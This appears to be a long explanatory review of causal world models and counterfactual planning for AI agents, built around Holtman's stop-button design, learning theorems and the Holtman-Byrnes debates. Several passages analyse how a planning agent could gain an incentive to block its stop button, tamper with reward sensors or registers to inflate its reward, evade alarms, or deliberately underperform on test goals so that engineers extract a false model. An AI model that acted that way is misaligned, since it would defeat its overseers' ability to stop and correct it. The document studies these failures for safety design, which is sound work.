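Random actions reveal less about arrows between parts of the environment that the agent cannot set separately. Suppose an unrecorded fault lights the lamp at one step and halts the machine at the next. A learner that relies on time order will conclude that the lamp causes the halts because it lights first. Varying the machine's speed at random would not correct this error, but covering the lamp at random would. This limitation affects counterfactual planning because a designer may want to cut an arrow that none of the agent's actions can cut. The agent's own experiments then cannot directly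 test the edited model.

### A separate predictor for each variable

A factored dynamics model uses the graph to divide one large prediction into small ones. Each variable's next value depends only on its parents at the current step:

P(s' | s, a) = P(s'₁ | parents of s'₁) × P(s'₂ | parents of s'₂) × …

For ten yes-or-no variables, a full table for a single action needs 1,024 × 1,023 probabilities, or more than a million. A factored model, which predicts each variable from its parents, needs only 80 if each variable has three parents. An action that sets a variable replaces only that variable's predictor, so the model can predict the effect of setting two variables together after seeing each one set alone. Causal Dynamics Learning, a method from 2022, learned which state variables and actions were the parents of each variable, and used the resulting graph to find a simpler description of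 the state that would work for many tasks.

In October 2026, Madapathi tested whether this makes a planner safer. The experiment used seven randomly generated worlds, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each model learned from a single run of 10,000 steps. At about half of those steps, the program set a random variable to a random value. A planner then received six candidate actions, simulated each for three steps, and rejected any that pushed a designated safety variable past its limit in simulation. If it rejected all six, it did nothing.

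The factored model recovered all the arrows in every 10-variable world and missed two to four of the roughly 60 arrows in the 20-variable worlds. Its three-step predictions were more accurate than those of the unstructured models in all 396 comparisons. The next table gives the planner's safety violations on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner with the true equations and 1 is the score of a planner whose model predicts that its actions will change nothing.

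| Planner's model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Factored, true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Factored, learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

No model was trained on examples in which two variables were set at once. In the 10-variable worlds, the factored model was clearly better on these new combinations, but its advantage on single settings was within the noise. For the unstructured models in the table, the planning program overwrote the variable that each action set, so they only had to predict what followed. Without this step, most of them did worse, so part of the benefit of causal structure comes from handling actions correctly.

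Even with the true graph, the planner fell well short of 0. The remaining errors came from noisy observations and imperfect estimates of how each variable responds. The test also favored the factored model, because the worlds had the same form as the model and the planner could observe every variable and knew which variable each action set.

The paper withdraws a much stronger claim from its first version, which reported 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, a standard neural network design. That version counted eight differences between the learned graph and the true one and treated this as precise recovery, but the true graph had eight arrows and the learned graph had none. A penalty on loops, borrowed from NOTEARS and unnecessary in a model with time steps, helped to remove all the arrows. The safety test did not reveal the problem because it only checked whether a model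 predicted that a variable would take the value it was set to. When Madapathi moved the test values inside the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

### When the true graph does not help

Language-model agents also may not use a causal graph in their prompt, even when it is correct. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, also from October 2026, compares graphs from several sources. Its own system, CausalCompose, records how a change in one module, such as a payment service, affects others, such as shipping, and draws an arrow from the changed module to each one that responds. It can also check an action's prerequisites and predicted effects before the agent acts. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and in two customer-service settings from τ-bench.

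| Source of the model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence model without causal structure | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Structure annotated by people (better of two versions) | 45.5 | 47.6 | 19.1 |
| Ground-truth graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose (discovered graph plus checks) | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The ground-truth graph did worse than the plain sequence model on Airline and worse than human annotations on ALFWorld. CausalCompose beat the ground-truth graph in all three settings. A discovered graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so CausalCompose's advantage probably comes from the checks. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the graph raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a discovered one.

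Most of these scores have no confidence intervals, and the paper describes them as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so chance alone could explain a gap of four points.

The paper also gives a guarantee for its discovered graphs. Suppose there are E true arrows and N trials for each. If a trial makes the relevant change with probability q and detects the response with probability r, the probability of missing any true arrow is at most

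E · exp(−Nqr).

With 20 arrows and q = r = 0.5, 24 trials per arrow bring this below 5%. But the guarantee does not cover false arrows, and the rule it applies to keeps an arrow after a single success. If a false arrow has a 2% chance of passing each trial by coincidence, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once in 24 trials. In a planning world, a false arrow from a stop button to the reward could give the agent a direct incentive to interfere with the button.

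### Finding the variables in images

All these methods start from a list of variables, but a robot with a camera starts from pixels. In Kori and Russo's example, a robot sees a table with a red block and a blue block. Its model has to find the objects and work out their positions and how they touch before it can look for causal arrows between variables. Researchers call this first step, getting variables from pixels, causal representation learning.

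Images alone usually do not determine which variables a model learns. A model could store the sum and difference of the two blocks' positions and predict exactly as well as one that stores each position separately. Under stronger assumptions, a learner can recover each variable except for its scale and its place in the list. Swapping the red and blue blocks' places in the list does not affect a planner if the actions are swapped to match, but a designer who wants to edit the red block still has to find out which place it occupies.

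In the last row of Madapathi's table, the model learned its own variables, and nothing in training made its third variable correspond to the third sensor. An instruction to set variable 3 could therefore change something other than what the third sensor measures. The learned graphs averaged 7.9 wrong arrows in the 10-variable worlds and 62 in the 20-variable ones.

One remedy is to record which variable each intervention changed, as the 2022 method CITRIS requires. BISCUIT, a 2023 method, does not need this record, but it assumes that each variable has its own pattern of when actions affect it and that these patterns vary over time. A stop button that nobody touches during training would not meet that condition.

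*Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) combines BISCUIT with a language model. The system learns from images paired with descriptions such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light".

1. One network compresses each image, and a second separates the result into independent causal variables.
2. A transition model learns how each described action changes those variables.
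3. A small set of labeled images shows which learned variables stand for the traffic light, the blue car and so on.
4. To plan, the language model proposes actions in words, the transition model predicts their results, and the system translates these back into words.

In tests on an 8 × 8 grid and in a simulated kitchen, the method did better than language models that reasoned without the causal model, especially on longer plans. It assumes that each image shows enough to determine every variable, so a button behind a closed door would violate this assumption. Symbol grounding also depends on the labeled images, and a labeling mistake would attach the wrong name to a variable.

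Finding the right variables does not determine the direction of every causal arrow between them. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses greedy equivalence search (GES) to infer the graph among hidden variables, and the result is again a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independencies.

### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can propose a causal graph from the variables' names alone. The usual objection is that it repeats causal statements from its training text. Gkountouras and colleagues write that such knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or inapplicable to a particular environment.

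How much this matters depends on the variables. Many books state that smoking causes cancer, so a graph based on them will have that arrow right. But no book describes how one particular factory is wired. For its warning lamp, a language model would probably output an arrow from the machine halting to the lamp lighting, since warning lamps usually light when a machine halts. If an electrician had wired this one so that switching on the lamp cuts the machine's power, the arrow would be backwards.

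Designers can use the proposal as a starting graph and correct it with a search such as Ejaz and Bareinboim's. If the record contains only halts and lamps, the search will keep the backwards arrow, since both directions score the same. If it also contains jams and wire shortages, the search can reject the backwards arrow, which wrongly implies that neither is associated with the lamp. If someone can run an experiment with the lamp, it would establish the arrow's direction without those extra variables.

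The objection applies less to language models that can act. For example, Rodionov's coding agent worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from its own moves. If such an agent proposes a causal graph, designers should ask it to log the experiments behind each arrow. They can then repeat those experiments and treat any arrow with no experiment behind it as a guess.

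## Do neural networks trained on experience learn a causal model?

Most learned world models are neural networks, with no graph or program that a person could read. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its predictions match recorded experience. Such a network can learn what actions cause, and according to several theorems, a sufficiently capable agent must have this knowledge in some form. But a network can predict accurately without it. The knowledge may also be spread through the same parameters that select the agent's actions, in which case a designer has no separate model to alter.

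### Planning in a compressed world

A camera image holds far more detail than a planner can search through, so neural planners usually work with a latent state, a shorter list of numbers that summarizes the image.

1. An encoder network turns the latest observation into a latent state.
2. A second network takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward.
3. The system repeats this prediction many times to produce an imagined future, called a rollout.
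4. A search compares rollouts and picks an action. Alternatively, the system uses rollouts to train a policy, which later acts without searching.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaced the game rules built into AlphaZero with a network of this kind. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at chess and shogi. At Go it played slightly better than AlphaZero, with a smaller network evaluating each position (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). It also achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games.

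MuZero's latent state only has to predict rewards, good moves and the likely final result. It never has to reproduce the board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect winning. One of Holtman's requirements for an agent with sensors is that its predicted sensor readings roughly match the real ones. This is hard to check for MuZero because it doesn't predict sensor readings.

The Dreamer agents also learn to reconstruct what they observe, so engineers can look at an imagined future and compare it with what actually happens. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without learning from human play.

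### Minecraft learned from recordings

The next version, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game, from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It learned first to predict the video, then to imitate the players and estimate rewards, and finally it improved its policy on rollouts inside its learned model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a general vision-language model and only imitated the players. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of games. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one.

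People also completed 14 of 16 tasks while playing inside the learned model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. After a player placed a few blocks, that earlier model would fill in large structures nobody had built. It seems to have predicted what builders usually do next instead of what the player's actions would cause. Holtman's predictor L⁻, which ignores the proposed action, makes the same kind of mistake.

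In Dreamer 4, a single network predicts the video, chooses actions and estimates rewards, and receives the current task as an input. Hafner and colleagues prevent the video predictions from using the task. In the recordings, players trying to mine iron often end up with iron, so a predictor given the task could forecast iron whatever the agent did. In Holtman's car factory, a predictor given the terminal's signal could similarly have relied on that signal instead of the agent's actions.

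Dreamer 4 learned much from video without recorded actions. When the developers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model kept at least 85% of the accuracy it gained from having all of them. In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) expect general world models to need large collections of ordinary video, and argue that using them well requires attention to causality. Dreamer 4's result is encouraging for learning from such video, but the test compared predicted frames with recorded ones, so it covered only actions that players had chosen.

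Like the skipper who felt the current, the players may also have acted on information that the model lacks, since its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. If they walked over a hill mainly when they remembered that no monster was behind it, the model will underestimate the danger of walking over hills.

Dreamer 4 chooses its actions without running any rollouts. This matters for counterfactual planning because if a designer changed only the part that estimates rewards, the agent would behave as before until someone retrained its policy with the new estimates. MuZero searches before every move, so a change to its predicted rewards could affect its next move. The effects of altering Dreamer 4's video predictions are harder to predict. The policy takes its input from the network that makes those predictions, so changing that network could immediately alter the agent's actions in unintended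 ways.

### What a bet can reveal about an arrow

We can infer what an agent must know from how well it behaves, without inspecting its network. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that is told how someone has changed its environment and must decide well without retraining. They prove that if it does this for enough changes, the environment's causal structure can be inferred from its decisions.

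In the factory with the warning lamp, suppose an agent can bet that the machine has halted, winning 10 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The bet is worthwhile when the probability of a halt exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Someone then covers the lamp and tells the agent they have done so. If halts light the lamp, the probability of a halt is still 20% and the agent should bet. If the lamp causes halts, the probability falls to 2.6% and the agent should decline. An agent that reliably makes the right choice must have the direction of causation right.

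An observer can also infer the 20% from the agent's choices. Suppose someone forces the machine to keep running with probability q. The bet then stops being worthwhile when 0.2 × (1 − q) = 1/11, which gives q ≈ 0.55. An observer who sees the agent stop betting at that value of q can put it into the equation and solve for the 20%.

The theorem has four main conditions.

- The agent decides well under every "local intervention", which sets or transforms one variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of these. This includes changes to variables that the agent cannot observe.
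- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions, which has measure zero.

An optimal agent's decisions then determine the graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences its utility. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, the error in each probability is at most some γ(δ), which is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak arrows in the graph may go undetected. Conversely, a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with small losses in expected utility.

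The third condition excludes the planning agents that Holtman specifies, whose actions change the world. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these agents, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a fully robust agent. Passively recorded data generally cannot determine which variable causes which, so by the theorem, no training method can produce such an agent from that data without further assumptions.

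### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can have up to n sub-goals in sequence and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's choices must not be random, and for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

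The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose we want the probability that a certain action restarts a machine. We give the agent the goal of trying the action 99 times and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of these outcomes. As r increases, a competent agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" near the median number of successes. If it switches at about r = 20, the probability is about 0.2.

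The formula gives weak guarantees for rare events. In the stop-button example, a predicted 1.1% chance of an explosion could make the agent block the button. Suppose the true chance is 1% and δ is 0.1. For goals with 101 sub-goals, the error bound is about 1.5 percentage points, larger than the true chance itself. Reducing it to 0.1 points would require an agent competent at goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that agents may never need to learn some unlikely transitions.

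The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. To act optimally, they need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. The paper proves that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. This exception doesn't cover Holtman's short-horizon agent if it plans eight steps ahead, and that agent has an explicit model anyway.

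In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues recover a transition function, the kind of object that Holtman calls L. It gives the effects of actions but not the causal arrows between variables within a single time step. For example, if a halt lights the lamp within one step, an agent can reach all its goals without getting the arrow from halt to lamp right, but it needs that arrow to cope with a covered lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals.

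### Average performance and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The estimate is worse for agents that act at random, because an agent that mixes two strategies need not know which is better. Recovery can also fail if every state looks the same to the agent, because the best policy may then not depend on the transition probabilities.

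Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and asks only for a low average loss, δ̄, over a set of test goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

t/√n + δ̄/c,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here t and c depend on a margin γ between 0 and 1/2, which the analyst chooses: c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). With γ = 1/4, δ̄ = 5% and n = 10,000, the two main terms add up to about 0.09.

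Because c is always below 1, this bound stays above 0.05 when the average loss is 5%, however long the goals are. An agent with a low average loss can also fail completely in a few places, so it could meet Nayebi's condition and still be entirely wrong about what happens after someone presses the stop button.

When part of the world is hidden, a simple bet shows only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, for each of K different lotteries. The mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average loss on these choices. With ten lotteries and zero average loss, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

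Another theorem shows that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two histories that call for opposite, confident bets, the agent must do badly in at least one of them. An agent therefore has to remember a button press to do well on questions about what follows it. If no question depends on the press, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to remember it.

The recovered model is causal only if choosing an action counts as an intervention, which Nayebi states as a separate assumption. Even then, the model can't be used to answer questions at the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, but counterfactual planning doesn't require those answers.

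### A model with no place to edit it

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The difference matters to anyone who wants to alter the model. Suppose engineers used a perfect planner to find the best action for every goal and history, stored the answers in a table, and deleted the planner along with its model. The table meets the theorem's conditions, so someone could recover the transition probabilities by looking up enough answers. But no entry in the table is a transition probability that the engineers could edit. To make the table ignore a stop button, they would have to compute new answers with an altered version of the deleted model.

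They could recover it from the table and give it to a new planner, which they could alter as Holtman proposes. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents for safety purposes, and their method needs only the agent's choices. However, the number of test goals grows in proportion to the product of n, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is on the order of 100,000 goals. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow about a billion states, which would require more than 10^18 goals.

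The accuracy of the extracted model also depends on how well the agent performs on the test goals. If the agent deliberately did badly on some of them, the engineers would extract a false model.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The theorems assume that an agent is competent at many goals. A network trained only to predict may learn much less. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east", and the network learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random walks. All three predicted a legal turn nearly every time.

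Making legal turns is weak evidence that a network has a map. The paper illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without checking which are full, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two harder tests. A network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. It should also still reach the destination when the researchers replace some of its turns with random legal detours. The shortest-route networks did badly on both tests. The random-walk network handled most detours, but it often allowed different continuations after equivalent routes. A map drawn from its rides contained physically impossible streets, and the researchers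 concluded that the network was far from having recovered the real map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map inside the random-walk network. The network's internal activity identified the taxi's current intersection, and the network used this information to choose turns. The researchers then changed the internal position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network made the correct final turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

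The table combines results from both papers. Its last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy.

| Training rides | Same continuations after equivalent routes (1 = perfect) | Valid rides with 10% random detours | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
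| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The random-walk network made mistakes because it sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the wrong intersection can become the strongest. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct pattern, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. So a network can produce routes that suggest its map is wrong even when the map is good.

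The original conclusion still looks right for the shortest-route networks. Rides that always take the shortest route contain no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, while random walks contain many. Random exploration helps Holtman's learner for the same reason. The random-walk network also had more data (91 million rides, against 31 million and 2.9 million for the other two networks), so the choice of routes may not explain the whole difference.

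### Ellipses and forces

A study of planetary orbits shows more directly how a model that forecasts well can fail under intervention. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. The forces it gave implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. The researchers concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb instead of Newton's mechanics.

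But the network didn't need forces for its original task. Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that small design changes determine which approach a network learns. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighboring symbols meant neighboring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that errors would not build up. Their network fitted ellipses when given a long history of positions, but developed an internal representation of gravitational force when given only the most recent ones.

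Both approaches work while nothing disturbs the planet. Now suppose a rocket briefly pushes it. An ellipse fitted to the whole history mixes positions from before and after the push, so its forecast is wrong. Newton's law needs only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − GM · r/|r|³ · Δt²,

where r is the planet's current position relative to the sun and GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity. Once both positions come from after the push, the forecast is right again. The ellipse is accurate for observation, while the force law also holds under this intervention.

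Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and restricting the model to a short memory suits that law. The same restriction would harm an agent that needs to remember whether someone pressed a button a minute ago. Designers of a planner for an unfamiliar environment would have to choose such restrictions without knowing the environment's laws, then test the learned model with interventions.

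### Agents built on language models

Many current agents have no separate world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes language models as implicit world models, alongside "world-action models" that learn prediction and action together. In a basic language-model agent, one network reads the instructions and history and outputs the next action.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Rodionov's coding agents have since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, so the score is poor evidence about current systems, though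 the same test could be run on them.

If a language-model agent can reliably reach many long goals, the theorems suggest that its choices contain accurate information about what actions do, but this doesn't give it a planning world in Holtman's sense. A designer can write in the prompt that the stop button does nothing, but this only adds text to the network's input and doesn't remove what the network learned about stop buttons in training. No diagram guarantees that the agent's actions will ignore what it learned. The designer would have to test the agent's behavior, and the tests could miss a situation in which the agent acts on that information.

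Builders can plan with a language model by using it only to predict the result of each possible action, having an ordinary search program compare the results, and letting nothing else control the agent's actions. The language model then serves as L, and the builders can change the reward or leave out the stop mode in the surrounding program.

This arrangement could be slower or less capable than letting the language model act directly. It also makes L more likely to contain a copy of the agent's own decision-making, one of the errors Holtman calls unlikely. Language models learn from text about AI systems, including how such systems respond to being stopped, so the model may predict that the agent will halt after a button press. That prediction would restore the incentive to block the button. Builders should therefore check that the predicted result of each action stays the same when they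 change what the prompt says about the agent taking it.

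## Can designers fix the outer structure and let learning fill in the rest?

A search program that uses a language model only for predictions is partly hand-coded and partly learned. The hand-coded part is the outer structure, the nodes and arrows that a designer fixes around the learned parts of a planning world. In 2021, Holtman and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, twice discussed online what such a structure can achieve.

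### A node that nobody can find

Holtman published the stop-button design as a blog post on 5 February 2021. Byrnes commented that he pictured an advanced agent's world model as a huge graphical model, which the agent learns from scratch and keeps changing. If one node stood for "I get turned off" and people knew which one, they could effectively delete it by blocking every inference that passed through it, or they could keep the agent from attaching a negative value to it.

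But Byrnes saw no reliable way to find the node. The agent could also reinvent the node after someone deleted it, since even an agent that had never been off could work out from other knowledge that someone might turn it off. The agent might also represent the same idea in four unconnected ways, and people would have to find all four. Byrnes asked whether Holtman imagined a programmer writing the world model by hand.

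Holtman replied that he did, but only for certain key parts. The designer draws the time steps, the actions, the rewards and, for the real agent, the stop signal. Each state node stands for the whole environment at one moment, including the factory, the workers and the button. Learning determines only L, which describes what happens inside the state nodes. Each state node could be expanded into a vast network, but the designer doesn't need to know what that network looks like.

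### Deleting a line of the program

The stop-button alteration is easy to locate because it lies outside L. Suppose the agent follows policy π. An accurate forecast of the next state s' then needs a rule with two cases:

- in "go" mode, P(s' | s) = L(s', s, π(s));
- in "stop" mode, P(s' | s) = L(s', s, Null), where Null is the action of doing nothing.

The altered planning world uses the rule's first line in both cases. The designer wrote the rule and can delete its second line without looking inside L or changing it.

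L may still contain many nodes that represent the button, and Holtman expects it to predict button presses fairly well. The simulated controller receives those predictions but continues anyway, because its program no longer includes an instruction to stop. A reinvented node could influence the plan directly in the agent Byrnes pictured, but in Holtman's agent it can affect the plan only by changing what L predicts for some state and action.

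This answers Byrnes's question for the stop button. Designers can check whether L still predicts correctly after the button is pressed, instead of having to find every representation of being turned off. The method works because the agent's own controller does the stopping, and the designers built that controller. It would not help them remove other knowledge, such as how to deceive people, that has no separate line in the program.

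### Where the drawn arrows enter the learned part

In the same reply, Holtman pointed out a weakness. Some of the designer's arrows cross the boundary of a state node, and L determines what they connect to inside. An arrow can therefore look right in the diagram but connect to the wrong thing.

The most important arrow is the one from the action, which should lead to the simulated motors so that L predicts the effect of whichever action the planner tries. If L instead computes the motor signals from a simulated copy of the agent's computer, it is a case of the predictor L⁻, which ignores the action.

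Arrows that leave the state node can also cause problems. In an example from Holtman's paper, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the agent's computer, where the reward function reads it. The arrow is correctly grounded, but it measures a number in the computer's input registers. A planner with an accurate model can raise that number by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor, or writing to the registers directly. Writing to the registers might also damage the software that runs the stop button.

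Designers can counter this with more hand-written pieces. Holtman first caps the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, no plan can then be worth more than B = 5,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 50,000. Holtman then adds alarms around the sensor and the computer, with a penalty of 200 × B for setting one off. A tampering plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 1% × 200 × 50,000 = 100,000, twice the most it could gain.

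A third measure is a decoy button that has weaker alarms and gives a reward larger than B. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms will press the decoy first, which stops the real agent. The planner does not avoid the decoy, because nothing stops the agent in the world it plans in. But all these measures depend on L predicting the alarms and the decoy correctly.

### A learned copy of the stopping rule

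Byrnes then asked whether the stop mode might reappear inside the state nodes. Holtman expected the learned part to contain a model of the button but not of the mode. A record of the agent's actions does contain the information needed to learn the mode, since every entry is a sample of its behavior. The paper describes a second learning system that could use these samples to predict the agent's policy, but Holtman leaves any such self-model out of the drawn planning world.

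L can still represent the agent's own computer, because an agent with limited sensors has to estimate the current state of the world, and that estimate may include the computer. Holtman accepts that the accuracy requirement on L does not prevent this. The requirement does forbid an L whose predictions follow the simulated computer instead of the action the planner is trying out.

The paperclip factory shows how much of this error the design can tolerate. Making paperclips forever is worth 100, and blocking the button costs the first step's output of 10. Suppose that at each step, with probability w, L predicts the response to a copy of the agent instead of the response to the planned action. The copy makes paperclips until someone presses the button and then does nothing. Allowing the press is worth

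10 + 0.9 × (1 − w) × 100 = 100 − 90w.

An attempt to block the button is worth 90 if the environment responds to it. If the environment responds to the copy instead, the press goes ahead and the value is again 100 − 90w. The planner therefore prefers blocking whenever 100 − 90w is less than 90, or when w is above 1/9 (about 11%).

Holtman's example of a half-and-half prediction corresponds to w = 1/2. Allowing the press is then worth 55, and trying to block it is worth 72.5. He also gave Byrnes the example of w = 1, where every plan is worth 10 because L does not depend on the plan. Holtman expects that agent to freeze up.

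L could make the same error without a detailed self-model. In the real record, output is always zero after a press because the agent always does nothing, so a learner could conclude that the press itself ends production. Holtman's preference for short functions makes this error less likely, since the single rule "no work, no output" covers the record both before and after a press. It is reasonable to expect the learner to favor that rule, and engineers can check whether it does with an off-policy test of the button.

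### Coding one table and learning the next

About six months later, Byrnes and Holtman returned to the subject. Byrnes had listed "learned world-models with hardcoded pieces" as an open problem and wrote that he expected advanced AI to learn its whole world model from scratch. Holtman objected that combining learned and hand-coded parts is almost routine software engineering. In a Bayesian network or causal graph, a programmer can write any node's table or function by hand or have a learning system fit it to data.

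In the factory example, the record of 1,000 days gives a 20% chance of a halt, and the old warning lamp was lit on 90% of days with a halt and 5% of days without one. Suppose the staff install a better lamp, which according to its data sheet lights on 99% of days with a halt and 1% of days without one. They keep the learned table for halts and write the new lamp's table by hand. The network then gives a 0.25% chance of a halt on a day when the lamp is dark, down from 2.6% with the old lamp, although nobody has collected any data with the new one.

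This works because the arrow runs from the halt to the lamp. A network with the arrow reversed stores how often the lamp is lit, how likely a halt is when the lamp is lit, and how likely a halt is when it is dark. Replacing the lamp changes all three numbers (from 0.22, 0.82 and 0.026 to about 0.206, 0.961 and 0.0025), so the staff could not keep any part of the old network. Mixing coded and learned tables therefore requires knowing the causal direction, just as predicting interventions does.

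Holtman added that early robots used hard-coded world models, and that builders of industrial robots and self-driving cars had never stopped hard-coding parts of theirs. Byrnes asked whether early programmers had really hard-coded which doors were open, so that the robot would drive into a closed one. Holtman explained that they usually hard-coded the processing that turned sensor signals into details of the model, and also had to hard-code whatever the robot needed to know but had no sensor for.

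### Teddy bears and people

Byrnes's main doubt was about new concepts. He took Holtman to be proposing a giant network in which the programmer supplies a node for everything, "from dowsing rods to infinite series". But an advanced robot would have to add its own unlabeled nodes, for things like a chess tactic it had just thought of or a piece of Styrofoam stuck to its leg.

The robot might then stop using the programmer's nodes as intended. It might represent an infinite series with a new node it built itself instead of the one provided, especially once it understood the subject better than the programmer did. It might also apply the programmer's node to the wrong things.

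Byrnes was most concerned about a built-in model of human beings, which designers might use to make an AI care about people. If the AI applied this model to teddy bears, it would weigh their supposed welfare against that of humans. If it learned its own model of people from scratch, as it would for a complicated machine, it could predict their behavior without using the built-in one. If designers had attached the AI's concern for people to the built-in model, that concern would no longer cover some or all of them.

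Holtman replied that his diagrams differ from networks of this kind because a single node represents a large part of the world, and all the complicated detail goes into the learned function L. A robot can invent any number of concepts inside L without adding a node to the diagram. He also suggested that the brain may not be a clear case of learning from scratch. Even if the connections in the visual cortex start with random strengths, evolution has fixed the broad wiring, which is a form of hard-coding.

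The reply clears up the misunderstanding but does not solve the teddy bear problem. Holtman said explicitly that his method does not edit opaque networks with a million nodes and is meant for changes that don't require decoding what the system has learned. A built-in human model does require decoding, because something has to identify which parts of the learned state represent people. A factory could give every worker a radio badge and treat the badge's signal as the person. A designer could then draw "person" as a node defined by a sensor reading, but the model would miss visitors without badges and count a teddy bear with a badge as a person.

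Byrnes's objection is weak against the stop button, which needs no concept of a person. Holtman deliberately avoided relying on one in an earlier design. When someone asked how an agent could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it, he answered that any press should stop the agent. He did not trust a learned system to tell the difference in every future emergency, and preferred to risk an occasional unnecessary stop.

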